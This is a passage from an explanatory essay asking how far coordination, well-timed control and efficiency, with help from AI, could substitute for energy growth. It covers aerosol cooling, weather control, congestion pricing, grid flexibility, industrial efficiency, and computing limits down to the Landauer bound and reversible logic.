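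The energy-equivalent factor is much smaller, because people could cool the planet in other ways. By the usual formula for carbon dioxide's warming effect, cutting that effect by one watt per square metre would mean removing nearly 600 billion tonnes of the gas from the air. Present machines need roughly 8 billion joules a tonne, so this would take 4.5 × 10^21 joules, or more than seven years of the world's energy supply. Spread over 50 years, that is about 2.9 terawatts. The aerosol fleet would use about a 500th of that, so its factor is around 500.

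Even this figure is too favourable to aerosols, because the flights would have to continue for as long as anyone wanted the cooling, while carbon dioxide removal is mostly a one-off job. Over 500 years the factor falls to about 50. Removing carbon dioxide would also stop it from making the oceans more acidic, which aerosols would not do. However, the oceans would release some of their own carbon dioxide as the amount in the air fell, which would raise the energy needed for removal.

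Redirecting sunlight doesn't raise a civilisation on the Kardashev scale either, because the sunlight goes back into space, where nobody can use it to smelt steel or run a computer. If that energy counted, turning back one watt per square metre would put humanity at about K = 0.87.

Information also seems unlikely to account for most of this leverage. Sulphuric acid droplets reflect sunlight no matter who releases them, and a well-timed flight is only slightly more effective than a badly timed one. AI could help choose latitudes and doses and adjust them as measurements came in. Some gains would come from better chemistry and engineering. Jordan Smith, Dykema and Keith (2018) consider carrying plain sulphur and converting it on board, which could cut the mass that aircraft must lift by a factor of 2 to 3 if the equipment is light enough.

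The aircraft are a harder problem than the calculation. Smith and Wagner conclude that a purpose-built high-altitude tanker would be neither technologically difficult nor prohibitively expensive. But Reflective, which maintains a research roadmap for the field, finds that existing aircraft would need substantial changes to reach the stratosphere at middle latitudes, and that the designs for reaching 18 to 20 kilometres lack engineering depth. In *The Technical Feasibility and Costs of SAI*, SRM360 expects a planetary-scale fleet to take many years to develop and cost tens of billions of dollars a year. A smaller programme near the poles could use modified aircraft flying at lower altitudes.

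Such a programme could also do harm. SimpliFlying's *Solar geoengineering, aviation & the future of climate control* mentions disrupted rainfall, unstable monsoons and "termination shock", a sudden rise in temperature if the flights stop. Termination shock would happen because the droplets are short-lived, which would also let operators correct a mistake within a year or two.

### Nudging the weather

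Information could matter far more for the weather, because the atmosphere is chaotic: small differences in its state grow into large ones. While a disturbance is still small, it grows roughly exponentially,

δ(t) = δ₀ e^(λt),

where δ₀ is its initial size and λ its growth rate. The push needed for a given effect therefore shrinks exponentially with lead time, whereas an asteroid's shrinks only in proportion to it.

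In 1990 the physicists Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed how to use this sensitivity for control. A chaotic system repeatedly passes close to steady states and repeating cycles, but these are unstable, so it soon drifts away from them. Their method is to wait until the system comes close to one and then keep it there with small corrections.

A simple example is the rule

x_next = r x (1 − x),

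which makes x jump about chaotically when r is 3.9. There is a resting point at x = 0.744, but a small distance from it grows by a factor of 1.9 at every step. If x is 0.001 too high, raising r from 3.90 to 3.91 for a single step brings it back. Without that correction, the error grows about a hundredfold in seven or eight steps, and any later correction has to be a hundred times larger too.

The meteorologist Ross Hoffman suggested in 2002 that people might control the weather in a similar way. In 2022 Takemasa Miyoshi and Qiwen Sun proposed a method for finding the right push. They ran many forecasts from slightly different starting points, then used the differences between those that led to the desired outcome and those that did not to work out which way to push. *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (2025) reports that the method exploited chaos effectively,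 but that there was no known published study applying it to a realistic simulation of the atmosphere.

*Regime identification and control of extremes in the non-autonomous Lorenz model* (2025) proposes "Weather Jiu-Jitsu", the use of small, well-timed disturbances to divert dangerous weather, and studies control in a highly simplified model of the atmosphere. It says that searching a full model for the best time, place and size of a disturbance would take too much computing to be practical. *Comparative Analysis of Black-Box Optimization Methods for Weather Intervention Design* (2025) tried automated searches in a more realistic simulation, but large interventions sometimes broke the model's physical consistency and made it fail.

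AI weather models learn from past weather and produce forecasts much faster than conventional simulations, so they could make the search for small, well-timed inputs practical. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026) alters the inputs of an AI weather model to change the rainfall it predicts. But changing a forecast doesn't show that the real weather would change too, and AI models may be least reliable at predicting how tiny disturbances grow rapidly, which this method depends on. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) examines how accurate AI weather models can miss this growth, known as the butterfly effect. In its tests of one such model, Pangu-Weather, differences between forecasts grew noticeably faster when the computer used less precise arithmetic, because rounding kept adding small random errors. Researchers could mistake that kind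 of growth for a way to steer the real atmosphere.

Forecast errors also limit how early anyone can push. If a forecast starts with an error ε and becomes useless when the error reaches Δ, its horizon is

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/ε).

If errors double every two days, making the initial measurements a hundred times more accurate extends the forecast horizon by only about 13 days. Real gains would be smaller, because errors at the smallest scales grow faster. Beyond the horizon, a small push still changes the weather, but nobody can tell whether the change will be for the better. The effects also spread to places nobody meant to alter.

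Even a small change to the atmosphere can take a huge amount of energy by human standards. Warming a layer of air one kilometre deep and 100 kilometres square by one degree takes about 1.2 × 10^16 joules, equal to about three megatons of TNT or more than ten minutes of humanity's entire energy use. Practical schemes therefore look for places where the weather will amplify a small input. In Project Stormfury, American aircraft seeded hurricanes with silver iodide, which makes supercooled water freeze and release heat. The project ended in 1983 without showing that this worked. Japan now has a research programme that aims to reduce heavy rainfall by 2050. No one has yet demonstrated leverage over the weather comparable to DART's, and any leverage figure would be a guess.

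### How much a controller must know

Three results from control theory set limits on all such schemes. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby published the oldest, the law of requisite variety, in 1956. Suppose a system can suffer D different disturbances, and each would lead to a different outcome if the controller always responded in the same way. A controller with R possible responses can then reduce the number of outcomes to D/R at best. In bits, with H for the variety of each,

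H(outcomes) ≥ H(disturbances) − H(responses).

Under Ashby's law of requisite variety, a controller with two responses to eight disturbances cannot reduce the number of possible outcomes below four. The law helps to explain the side effects of aerosol cooling. A programme that can vary its dose at five latitudes has too few controls to set rainfall separately in 200 countries. AI can find the best of the available responses, but adding new ones requires more equipment.

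The data-rate theorem, which control theorists established around 2000, gives the speed at which information must reach the controller of an unstable system. If an error grows by a factor a at each step, where a is greater than 1, the controller must receive more than

log₂ a

bits per step on average. The reason is simple. The range of possible states widens a-fold at each step, and each bit of measurement can at best halve it. In the example above, a is 1.9, so the controller needs at least 0.93 bits per step. A system with several unstable directions needs the sum of their rates. For errors that double every two days, the requirement is only half a bit per day in each direction, but the atmosphere has a vast number of them.

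Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd asked how much a controller gains from measuring at all. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, they proved that

ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C).

Here ΔH_closed is the most a controller can reduce uncertainty about a system's state using measurements, and ΔH_open is the most it can reduce that uncertainty without them. I(X;C) is the information the controller has about the system, X. *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* states that each bit of measurement lets the controller reduce uncertainty by at most one extra bit.

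Apophis shows how more knowledge can reduce the force needed to deflect an asteroid. The keyhole was about 45,000 times narrower than Earth as a target, so aiming for it took about 15 more bits of knowledge about the asteroid's position. The push needed was about 25,000 times smaller, which is between 14 and 15 halvings, so each extra bit roughly halved the force. The two factors are similar because the same close pass that magnified the effect of the push also narrowed the target.

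None of the three limits sets a minimum energy for the push itself. Thermodynamics does set a minimum for erasing information, the Landauer limit of about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules per bit, but erasing a trillion bits at that limit would take only about three billionths of a joule. Real sensors and computers use far more. Still, basic physics allows small inputs to have enormous effects wherever a system is sensitive enough and the controller knows enough about it.

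### Tasks with no lever

Most uses of energy are not this sensitive to small inputs. An asteroid, a sunbeam and a storm already carry the energy, and the controller only has to redirect it. Iron ore is stable, so a small input cannot trigger its conversion to steel, however well-timed. Separating a tonne of iron from its oxide takes at least 6.6 billion joules. Steelworks that start from ore use around 20 billion per tonne, so even a perfect process would have an energy-equivalent factor of only about 3.

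Lifting similarly requires a minimum amount of energy. Raising a tonne by one kilometre takes at least 9.8 million joules, however good the planning or forecasting. For the aerosol fleet, which would lift ten million tonnes 20 kilometres each year, the minimum averages about 62 megawatts, but the aircraft would use nearly a hundred times as much. Better machines could close some of that gap.

The energy needed for heating is less fixed. Heat pumps can draw most of their heat from the outside air, and good insulation can greatly reduce the heat a house needs to stay warm. But these savings come from equipment, and they cut energy use by a factor of a few, or perhaps ten, rather than a million.

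Well-timed inputs can give humanity control over a few large hazards using very little energy, but they do little to make up the 500-fold gap between its present power and Type I. Asteroid defence accounts for practically none of the world's energy use, so a leverage of 50 million there leaves the overall factor for energy services at 1. Such inputs barely change the energy needed for steel, transport and hot water.

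## Wasted energy that better coordination could recover

There is no easy way to reduce the energy that steel, transport and hot water require, but people also waste energy in supplying them. Some of this waste comes from inefficient engines and draughty houses, and recovering it takes new equipment. Some arises because choices that make sense for each person can combine to produce a bad result, and coordination alone could in principle recover that part.

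### The price of anarchy

The British economist Arthur Pigou gave the classic example in 1920. Two roads lead from a suburb to a city. The long road always takes an hour. The short road takes x hours, where x is the share of drivers using it, so it takes half an hour if half of them use it and an hour if they all do. The short road is never slower, so everybody takes it and the average trip lasts an hour. If a planner could send a share x of the drivers along the short road and the rest along the long one, the average in hours would be

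x · x + (1 − x) · 1 = 1 − x + x².

This is lowest at x = 1/2, where it equals 0.75. Half the drivers save 30 minutes and nobody arrives later than before.

In road networks, the price of anarchy is the ratio of total travel time when drivers choose routes selfishly to the lowest possible total. Here it is 1/0.75, or 4/3. In *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, Roughgarden and Tardos (2001) proved that no road network, however large, exceeds this ratio if the travel time on each road increases linearly with its traffic.

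Other researchers later found a shorter proof that shows more clearly where the 4/3 comes from. Let f be the traffic on a road when drivers choose selfishly, and g the traffic under the best plan. Selfish drivers already take their fastest routes, so the plan can save time only by relieving congested roads. If a road's travel time is ax + b when it carries traffic x, each of the g drivers saves a(f − g), and together they save a(f − g)g. That product is largest when g is half of f, so it never exceeds af²/4, which is at most a quarter of the (af + b)f that selfish drivers spend on the road. The plan can therefore save at most a quarter of the total time, so selfish driving takes at most 1/(1 − 1/4) = 4/3 times as long as the best plan.

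Drivers' selfish route choices can waste more time where congestion rises more steeply with traffic. *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025) gives formulas for the worst-case ratio of total travel time under selfish routing to the minimum possible. The ratio is about 1.6 if travel time rises with the square of traffic and 1.9 if it rises with the cube. Roughgarden and Tardos showed that it has no upper limit if there is no restriction on how travel time rises with traffic. If a road stays fast until it is nearly full and then jams, keeping a few drivers off it saves time for almost everyone.

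Real road networks seem to do much better than the worst case. Youn, Jeong and Gastner (2007), in *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, simulated traffic on the main roads of three cities, with delays that rise as the tenth power of traffic. Delays that rise this steeply allow a ratio of up to 3.5, but the highest ratios they reported were 1.30 in Boston, 1.28 in New York and 1.24 in London. Each figure is a peak for traffic between one pair of places, not a measurement of the whole city. For Singapore, *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017) cites an estimate that the ratio's upper bound is between 1.11 and 1.22. *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* (2019) reports that the ratio returns to 1 in both very light and very heavy traffic. In very light traffic there is no congestion to avoid, and in very heavy traffic the alternative routes are full too.

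Better information does not recover this loss. Youn and colleagues assumed that every driver knew the whole network and what everyone else was doing, and they still found the waste. A navigation app that finds each user the fastest route would lead to the same selfish result. Under Pigou's plan, a driver on the long road can see that switching would cut the trip from 60 minutes to just over 30, so drivers will abandon the plan unless something holds them to it.

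A toll could do this by charging each driver for the delay they cause others. On the short road that delay is x hours, so travel time and toll together are equivalent to 2x hours. This equals the hour on the long road exactly when half the drivers take each. AI could calculate such tolls for a whole city and update them every minute, but the city would have to agree to charge them.

The price of anarchy on roads also measures travel time, and saving time doesn't necessarily save energy. Cars waste fuel in traffic jams, but the planner in Pigou's example sends half the drivers on a longer route, which may use more fuel. The factor of 4/3 therefore probably overstates how much energy coordination could save in transport.

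### Peaks on the power grid

The cost of supplying more electricity rises steeply as the grid nears capacity. Extra demand costs little to meet on a mild night, but on the hottest afternoon of the year it may require another power station. Households and firms seldom pay prices that reflect this difference, so many use power at the same time and utilities have to build for the peak.

*Rethinking Load Growth*, a Duke University study (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025), measured how much electricity demand varies over time in 22 grid regions that together serve 95% of peak demand in the United States. In a typical region, average demand was 53% of the peak. If demand held steady at its peak level, the same equipment could in principle deliver almost twice as much electricity.

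They then asked how much new demand the grid could take if the new users agreed to cut back when demand was highest. They took hourly demand from 2016 to 2024, added a constant load, and reduced that load whenever the total would have passed the highest seasonal peak in those years.

| Share of the new load's annual energy given up | New load the grid could take | Hours a year with some reduction | Average length of a reduction |
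|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 gigawatts | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 gigawatts | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 gigawatts | 366 | 2.5 hours |
| 5% | 215 gigawatts | 1,848 | 4.5 hours |

The first row is equivalent to 10% of the country's peak demand and would require about 85 hours of reduced use a year. Most of the reductions are partial. The new users could keep at least half of their load running in 88% of the affected hours, and at least three-quarters in 60%.

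Some large users can already cut back this far. Deloitte's *AI for energy systems* describes a field trial in which AI systems reduced power use by 25% for three hours during peak demand. A cut of that size would be enough in about 60% of the hours that Norris and colleagues identified. They also mention a bitcoin-mining company in Texas that reduced its load by as much as 95% at peak times, and in one month earned more from doing so than from mining. Bitcoin mining is an unusually easy case because stopping it for a few hours disrupts very few people.

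Norris and colleagues warn against reading their figures as an accurate estimate of what the grid could take. They left out transmission limits and how quickly power stations can raise their output, both of which would lower the totals. They also left out the reserve capacity that operators keep above the highest recorded peak, which would raise them.

Power lines also have unused capacity. *Energy and AI* (2025), a report by the International Energy Agency (IEA), notes that operators usually give each line one fixed limit, although a line can safely carry more when wind or cold air cools it. Lines can typically carry 20–30% more than their rated maximum for about 90% of the year. Adjusting the limits to the weather could free 115 to 175 gigawatts of transmission capacity worldwide, for a fraction of the $35–52 billion that equivalent new lines would cost. One American utility saved $65 million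 in a year by adjusting the limit on a single line.

The method works without AI, although AI can help operators decide how to use the extra capacity. Most operators have yet to adopt the method, which the IEA blames on cautious habits and regulations that give them little reason to get more out of existing lines. In the IEA's survey of grid operators from 13 countries, only 23% used AI in real-time operations.

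All of this saves equipment and time. The time may be worth more than the equipment, since some American utilities report waits of up to 7 to 10 years for a new connection. The energy savings are very small, because the new users still need their electricity. New load of 76 gigawatts would add roughly 0.17 terawatts to humanity's energy supply at Gurses's ratio of 2.3 units of primary energy per unit of electricity, raising K by about 0.0004.

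### What known uses of AI could save

Actual energy savings have to come from running power stations, factories, vehicles and buildings better. The IEA's 2026 update, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save over 13 exajoules a year by 2035 if companies overcome the barriers to adopting them, chiefly a lack of digital skills. That is 3% of the energy delivered to the world's final users, or a factor of 1.03.

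The savings are small partly because companies in heavy industry already manage their energy costs closely. The steelmaker ArcelorMittal used AI to adjust a plant in Luxembourg in real time and saved 3%. A similar project at a Czech cement works saved 2.2%. Companies in light industry focus less on energy, and a few showcase factories that combined AI with robotics and other changes have cut their energy use per unit of output by 25–42%. The IEA therefore expects light industry to save more than heavy industry (5.2 exajoules against 3), although it uses less than a third of industrial energy. Many smaller firms in light industry lack the sensors and data that AI would need.

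Power stations could save fuel as well. According to the IEA, better operation and maintenance could get 6–8% more electricity from the same coal and gas, saving 200 million tonnes of coal and 95 billion cubic metres of gas a year. This comes to about 9 exajoules. Even if none of this overlaps with the 13 exajoules, the two together total less than 4% of today's primary energy supply, and the factor is still only about 1.04.

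Such estimates cover only what companies have already tried, so they may be far too low for the AI of the 2030s. A more capable system might redesign a whole supply chain rather than adjust a furnace, as today's systems do. It would still face physical limits, such as the factor of about 3 for steel made from ore.

Economic growth driven by AI may also use up the energy that AI saves. The IEA's 2026 update estimates that this growth could raise world energy demand by 1–4% in 2035, compared with the 3% saving. People would get more goods and services per unit of energy, but total energy use might not fall.

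### Capital and workers in the wrong places

Economies also waste resources by putting workers, machines and money where they add less output than they would elsewhere, a problem that seems well suited to better planning. If an extra worker would add twice as much output at one textile mill as at another, moving a worker from the second mill to the first raises total output without using more labour.

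Hsieh and Klenow (2008), in *Misallocation and Manufacturing TFP in China and India*, estimated how much output the two countries lost this way. They compared plants within narrowly defined industries and found much larger gaps between them than in the United States. If China and India had allocated capital and labour as well as American industry did, the same inputs would have produced 30–50% more manufacturing output in China and 40–60% more in India. With fully efficient allocation within each industry, output could double, according to Hsieh and Klenow's slides on the same work.

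The case for a substantial gain from coordination is strongest here, because no new invention is needed. But the estimates cover only manufacturing in two countries, with data mostly from the 1990s and early 2000s. Some of the gaps may also come from errors in company records, or from differences between plants that no planner could remove.

The gain in output equals an energy-equivalent factor only if the extra output needs no extra energy. The energy used to light and heat a factory depends mostly on the building, but melting metal or firing bricks takes nearly twice the heat for twice the output. The factors of 1.3 to 1.6, and 2 for perfect allocation, are therefore upper limits.

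AI could help investors and managers find the plants where capital and workers would be most productive. It would help less where misallocation is deliberate, as when a state bank keeps a failing steelworks open to protect jobs. The bank may already know the money would earn more elsewhere.

### Better devices and better buildings

Changing the equipment could save much more energy. In *Engineering Fundamentals of Energy Efficiency*, Cullen (2009) traced the world's energy from fuel to final service and divided the equipment it passes through into two groups. Conversion devices, such as engines, boilers and light bulbs, turn energy into a more useful form. Passive systems, such as houses and car bodies, hold the useful energy for a while and provide warmth or movement before losing it as low-temperature heat.

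Cullen, Allwood and Borgstein (2011), in *Reducing energy demand*, calculated that practical design changes to passive systems could save 73% of the world's energy use. Much of the saving would come from thicker insulation and lighter vehicles. The same services would then take 27% of the energy, so each unit of energy would provide about 3.7 times as much service.

Cullen calculated that conversion devices could in theory save 89% of the energy, a factor of 9. No real engine or boiler can reach its theoretical limit, so the practical gain is smaller. If better devices saved another quarter of the energy that remained after the changes to passive systems, the total saving would be a factor of 5. That is equivalent to a rise of 0.07 on the Kardashev index, about a quarter of the 0.27 that separates humanity from Type I. This estimate assumes no rebound, the tendency of people to use more of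 an energy service when it becomes cheaper, but Cullen considers rebound unavoidable.

Hardly any of this comes directly from coordination, since better scheduling doesn't insulate walls. A supporter of coordination could reply that the designs already exist, and ask why people haven't adopted them. Sometimes the reason is a conflict of interests. A landlord would pay for insulation, but the tenant would get the lower heating bill. Drivers feel safer in cars that are heavier than other people's, so they all buy heavier ones and burn more fuel without becoming any safer from one another.

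This is a good argument, because agreement could save many times more energy than better scheduling. But somebody still has to make the insulation and fit it to hundreds of millions of homes. Coordination may get that work started, but the factor of 3.7 also depends on the work itself, and the gain can be made only once.

### How far the savings reach

The factors differ in quality as well as in size, and not all of them can apply together.

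| Change | Energy-equivalent factor | Equivalent rise in K | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known uses of AI, by 2035 | about 1.03 | 0.001 | Better control, with sensors and data |
| Ending selfish routing, worst case with linear costs | 4/3 at most | 0.012 | Coordination |
| Allocating capital and labour as well as the US did | 1.3–1.6 at most | 0.011–0.020 | Coordination |
| Perfect allocation within industries | 2 at most | 0.030 | Coordination |
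| Practical changes to passive systems | 3.7 | 0.057 | New buildings and vehicles, or major repairs |
| Conversion devices at their theoretical limit | 9 | 0.096 | New devices, better than any that can exist |
| Matching Type I | 526 | 0.27 | |

For a generous estimate of what coordination could do without new devices, suppose that perfect allocation doubled output everywhere without using more energy, and that coordination also removed a separate loss from selfish choices, by a factor of 4/3, in every activity, not just driving. The combined gain would be a factor of 2.7, equivalent to a rise in K of 0.043. The true figure is probably well below this, because richer economies have less misallocation to correct and many activities have no congestion.

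Multiplying in both of Cullen's savings, one of which is a theoretical limit that no device can reach, gives a factor of about 90. Even then, humanity would need almost six times its current energy use to match the services of a Type I civilisation that used energy as wastefully as people do now.

The figure for passive systems reflects what engineers consider practical, so ninety is not a physical limit. A house with perfect insulation would need almost no heating, and a train in a vacuum tube would lose almost no energy to the air. Future engineers may get well past 3.7, but they would do so by building different houses and trains rather than through better coordination.

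### Whether anyone needs Type I power

Matching Type I services is a sensible goal only if people have a use for them. In *Providing decent living with minimum energy*, Millward-Hopkins, Steinberger and colleagues (2020) estimated how little energy would give everyone a decent life. They listed material needs, including food, housing, hot water, schools, hospitals, phones and transport, and added up the energy needed to supply them with the most efficient technology available.

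One study found that in 2050 everyone could live decently on over 60% less final energy (energy as delivered to users) than the world uses today. Total use would return to the level of the 1960s, even though the population would be three times as large as it was then. If primary energy fell in proportion, humanity's Kardashev rating (K) would drop from 0.73 to about 0.69.

The 60% does not convert into an energy-equivalent factor, because people in this scenario do not get everything they get now. Part of the saving comes from better technology and part from giving things up. The countries that now use the most energy per person could cut their consumption by about 95%. Millward-Hopkins and colleagues concede that estimates built up from a list tend to be too low, since it is easier to leave out something essential than to count it twice.

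Their review of other research offers a less austere standard. Across countries, social outcomes improve by less and less as energy use rises, and level off above 100–150 gigajoules of primary energy per person a year. The world average is now about 80. If all eight billion people had 150, humanity would use 38 terawatts, twice today's supply, and its K would be 0.76. At Type I, the same population would have over 39,000 gigajoules each.

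Human needs may not stop at 150 gigajoules. Some of the measures behind this finding have a ceiling (a country cannot teach more than 100% of its children to read), so they were bound to level off. Needs also change. Foragers lived on about 5 gigajoules a year and people in 1850 on just over 20, and neither would have listed hospital scanners or computer networks as necessities. Nobody has lived in a society with 39,000 gigajoules per person, so no survey can show what people would do with that much energy.

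Still, it is hard to see how today's population could use Type I power for its own comfort. At 150 gigajoules a year each, it would support about two trillion people. A civilisation might want that much power to support a larger population or to pursue projects that have little to do with living standards, such as computation on a huge scale or settling other planets. Repairing the climate would not require it, since removing hundreds of billions of tonnes of carbon dioxide over 50 years would take about 15% of today's energy supply.

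For ordinary human welfare, how energy is distributed matters more than how much the world uses. Studies reviewed by Millward-Hopkins and colleagues estimate that a high level of human development takes from 30 to over 100 gigajoules per person, depending on the country. The world average of 80 falls within that range, yet billions of people lack basic necessities. Providing these would mean building homes, clinics and power lines and dividing the world's energy differently, but it need not take much more energy in total.

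## More computation from each joule, and where that stops

Physics allows only modest efficiency gains in steel and transport, but much larger ones in computation. The energy needed for one basic operation has fallen by a factor of trillions since 1950, and it could in principle fall by another factor of several hundred thousand. AI forecasts, plans and bargains by computing, so if efficiency can replace energy growth anywhere, it should be able to do so in computation.

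### Why erasing a bit costs heat

Computers constantly overwrite bits in memory, which erases the old values. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that this erasure must release heat.

A box containing a single gas molecule illustrates the reason. The bit is 0 if the molecule is in the left half and 1 if it is in the right half. To reset the bit to 0 without checking its value, an operator slides a piston in from the right until only the left half remains. The molecule pushes back with a pressure of kT/V, where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the temperature and V is the volume. Adding up the work as the volume shrinks from V to V/2 gives

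W = kT ln 2.

At a constant temperature, the molecule has no more energy at the end than at the start, so all of this work passes into the surroundings as heat. This heat is the Landauer limit, about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature. The limit applies to any kind of bit because resetting reduces two possible states to one. That makes the bit less disordered, and the second law of thermodynamics requires the disorder of the surroundings to increase by at least as much.

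Gurses cites an experiment in which physicists reset a microscopic bead that could sit in either of two wells. The more slowly they reset it, the closer the energy used came to the limit. Chips work fast and use far more energy. A logic gate in a high-performance chip uses about 0.65 femtojoules (0.65 × 10^-15 joules) each time it switches, or about 1.5 femtojoules including losses in generating and delivering the electricity. The larger figure is roughly 500,000 times the limit.

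### A scale that counts operations

Gurses ranks civilisations by how many such operations they could perform each second. An operation sets one two-way choice in matter, such as the state of a switch, to a chosen value, whatever its value was before. A civilisation with power P that spends energy ε on each operation can perform at most

Ω = P / ε

operations per second. With 1.9 × 10^13 watts and 1.5 femtojoules per operation, humanity could perform 1.3 × 10^28.

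To put this on the same footing as the Kardashev index K, Gurses adds an efficiency index B:

Ξ = K + B, where B = log10(ε₀/ε) / 10.

Here ε₀ is the Landauer limit at 2.7 kelvin, the temperature of empty space. B is zero for a civilisation that computes at this limit and negative for one that uses more energy per operation. For present logic gates B is −0.78, so humanity's Ξ is 0.73 − 0.78 = −0.05. Cutting the energy per operation to a tenth raises Ξ exactly as much as using ten times the power, which is what a supporter of coordination would want from a scale.

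In 1998 the cosmologist John Barrow proposed an inward scale, which ranks civilisations by the smallest things they can manipulate rather than by the power they use. It runs from objects of their own size, through genes, molecules, atoms, nuclei and elementary particles, to the structure of space and time. Barrow looked inward because manipulating large things takes huge amounts of energy, while working at smaller scales had proved to take less.

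Gurses finds that smaller devices have used less energy, but that the minimum is the same at every size. Erasing a random bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, whether the bit is stored in the position of a large switch or the spin of an electron. Miniaturisation can therefore only bring a civilisation closer to this limit.

### From ENIAC to El Capitan

For most of history, people got more calculation mainly by using more energy. Gurses estimates that an expert using an abacus takes 12 joules per operation, counting their food energy. A Comptometer, a key-driven adding machine, took 2.2 joules in 1913. ENIAC, an early electronic computer, was much faster but took 3.2 joules of primary energy in 1950.

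By 2025 the American supercomputer El Capitan needed 5.9 × 10^-13 joules, 12.7 orders of magnitude less than ENIAC. Humanity's power use rose about six-fold over the same period, or 0.8 orders of magnitude. Measured in orders of magnitude, efficiency therefore accounts for about 94% of the gain in potential computation. The comparison is slightly inexact because ENIAC added decimal numbers and El Capitan multiplies and adds 64-bit ones, but Gurses gets 94–95% when comparing the same kind of operation in both years.

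The energy-equivalent factor is about 5 trillion. Doing El Capitan's work at ENIAC's efficiency would take nearly 4 × 10^20 watts, about 2,000 times the sunlight that reaches Earth. In this one activity, computing, efficiency has already replaced far more energy than a Type I civilisation would have.

The comparison overstates the benefit of efficiency, though, because nobody would have paid for that much computation at 1950 prices. People found uses for it as it became cheap, and many of those uses must be worth much less per operation than the calculations governments built the first computers to do. People can now compute 5 trillion times as much with a joule, but that figure is a poor guide to how much better off the extra computation makes them.

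### How much room is left, and how fast it is closing

Gurses also calculates what different improvements would add for present logic gates. The table includes the electronics industry's own roadmap for comparison.

| Change | Energy-equivalent factor for computation | Rise in Ξ |
|---|---|---|
| Gates on the industry roadmap for 2033 | 2 | 0.03 |
| Reaching Type I power with present gates | 526 | 0.27 |
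| Gates at 100 times the room-temperature limit | about 5,000 | 0.37 |
| Gates at the room-temperature limit | about 500,000 | 0.57 |
| Releasing heat at 2.7 kelvin instead of 300 | 110 at most | 0.20 at most |

The third row allows for reliability. Thermal motion can flip a switch if the energy barrier holding it in place is small, and a barrier of about 100 times the Landauer limit would make such errors extremely rare. A switch that works slowly enough can recover most of that energy, so reliability does not set a hard limit.

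Bringing gates to the room-temperature limit would give humanity about a thousand times as much extra computation as reaching Type I. This strongly supports the view that energy is not the bottleneck, since most of the room for growth in computation lies in better devices. But the roadmap's projected improvement over ten years is only a factor of 2.

Efficiency once improved much faster. The energy researcher Jonathan Koomey wrote that the number of computations per kilowatt-hour had doubled about every 1.5 years since 1946 (*Technology Review reported today on our computing efficiency trends analysis*), a trend that became known as Koomey's law. According to the trade magazine Electronic Design, the doubling time lengthened to about 2.6 years after 2000, as the physics of very small transistors began to limit chipmakers.

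Supercomputers show a similar slowdown. In *Our analysis of supercomputer efficiency over time*, Koomey found a doubling time of 2.1 years between 2009 and 2019. *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (2025) reports that the best machines went from 4.5 billion operations per joule in 2013 to 65 billion in 2023, which works out at a doubling every 2.6 years. It also reports no significant improvement in the latest rankings.

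The remaining factor of 500,000 would take about 50 years at 2.6 years per doubling, or nearly two centuries at the roadmap's pace. The actual time may fall between the two, because the roadmap covers only gate switching, and whole computers can also improve by moving data around less.

AI chips have also become more efficient by using less precise arithmetic. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) lists Nvidia's B200 chip at about 4 trillion operations per joule with 16-bit numbers and 40 trillion with 4-bit numbers. These gains will soon run out, because a number needs at least one bit. Nvidia's newer R200 performs only about 25 trillion 4-bit operations per joule, although Sharma notes that complete systems built from it save energy in other ways.

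*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the practical floor for current chip technology at around 100 femtojoules per operation and concludes that further progress will need new devices and materials. The floor depends on the kind of operation, since the B200's 4-bit operations already take only 25 femtojoules at peak, but history supports the conclusion about new devices. Gurses estimates that shrinking components accounts for at most half of the fall in switching energy since 1950. The rest came with the change from vacuum tubes to transistors, and nobody can schedule a similar change.

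### Computing without erasing

Even perfect devices would eventually reach the Landauer limit. A civilisation could then perform more operations only by using more power, releasing its heat somewhere colder, or computing without erasing bits.

Ordinary logic routinely erases bits. An AND gate takes in two bits and outputs one, which is 1 only if both inputs are 1. If the output is 0, any of three input pairs could have produced it. Reversible logic keeps enough information to recover the inputs. The physicist Charles Bennett showed that any computation can work this way. The computer saves its intermediate results, copies the answer, then runs backwards, which returns its working memory to its original state without erasing any bits. If the computer runs slowly enough, its logic has no minimum energy requirement.

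Avoiding erasure takes more memory and more steps. Thumann and Soloveichik (2026), in *Energy-optimal scheduling for clocked reversible computing*, studied a computer that can store only a fixed number of checkpoints (saved copies of its state). With S checkpoints, it can advance at most 2^(S−1) steps and still clear its intermediate data without erasure. Each extra checkpoint doubles the maximum number of steps but nearly triples the number of operations.

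The best plan is therefore often a mixture of reversible operations and erasures. In one of their examples, the computer has four checkpoints, and an erasure takes eight times as much energy as a reversible operation. The schedule that uses the least energy advances four steps with nine reversible operations and one erasure, for a total of 17 units of energy, or 4.25 per step. Erasing every old checkpoint would take 9 units per step, so avoiding most erasures saves only a factor of about 2.

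Reversible design saves more energy when erasing a bit uses much more energy than a reversible operation, as it does in some circuits. Adiabatic circuits change their voltages gradually so that they can recover the charge. According to *RENESIS* (2026), when such a circuit erases a bit, it loses the full switching energy, which is far more than the Landauer limit. Reversible design could therefore save energy long before ordinary chips get near that limit.

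Laboratory results are encouraging but narrow. In *Demonstration of Superconductor Shift Registers with Energy Dissipation Below Landauer's Thermodynamic Limit*, Tolpygo, Golden and Semenov (2025) moved bits around a superconducting ring while dissipating less than the Landauer limit of kT ln 2 per shift, at up to 1.4 billion shifts a second. This doesn't violate Landauer's principle because moving a bit destroys no information. But moving bits isn't a logic operation, and when they included components designed for reversible logic, the energy rose to about 16 times the limit.

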